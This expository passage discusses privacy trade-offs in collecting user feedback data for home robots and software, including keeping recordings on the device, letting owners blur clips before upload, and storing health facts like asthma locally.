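A button press alone carries little information, so developers want the surrounding data. Besides button presses, Mozilla's privacy notice for its extension lists when people watched a video, how many they watched, and their language and country. Mozilla deletes the internet addresses it collects within 90 days. A home robot's report might include video of a bedroom, and a car's might show the faces of people on the pavement. The owner can agree to share data only for herself, not for her guests or passers-by.

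The developer can have the robot send less than the full recording. To learn that pushing a box over a rug is unacceptable, the learner needs only the action, the type of surface and the label, which the robot can extract before any data leaves the house. But if the cause of a fault is something the robot doesn't store as a feature, an engineer may need to see the recording to find it.

A compromise is to upload the short description automatically and keep the recording on the robot for a week. If an engineer needs the recording, the company asks the owner, shows her the clip and lets her cut or blur it before uploading it. Ten or twenty seconds of video may be enough for a fault she reported at once, while a scratch she found in the evening could require hours. The company can delete the clip once it's labeled, but that doesn't remove the clip's influence from a system already trained on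 it.

Privacy also affects who reports. If every press of the button sends a video, people who care most about privacy will stop pressing it, and the developer will learn least about their homes. Protecting minorities can require more personal data. To find out that a scented spray harms people with asthma, the developer has to know who has asthma, or at least let owners mention it in a report. The robot could store the fact that someone has asthma locally and switch off its spray, without sending anyone's medical details to the company.
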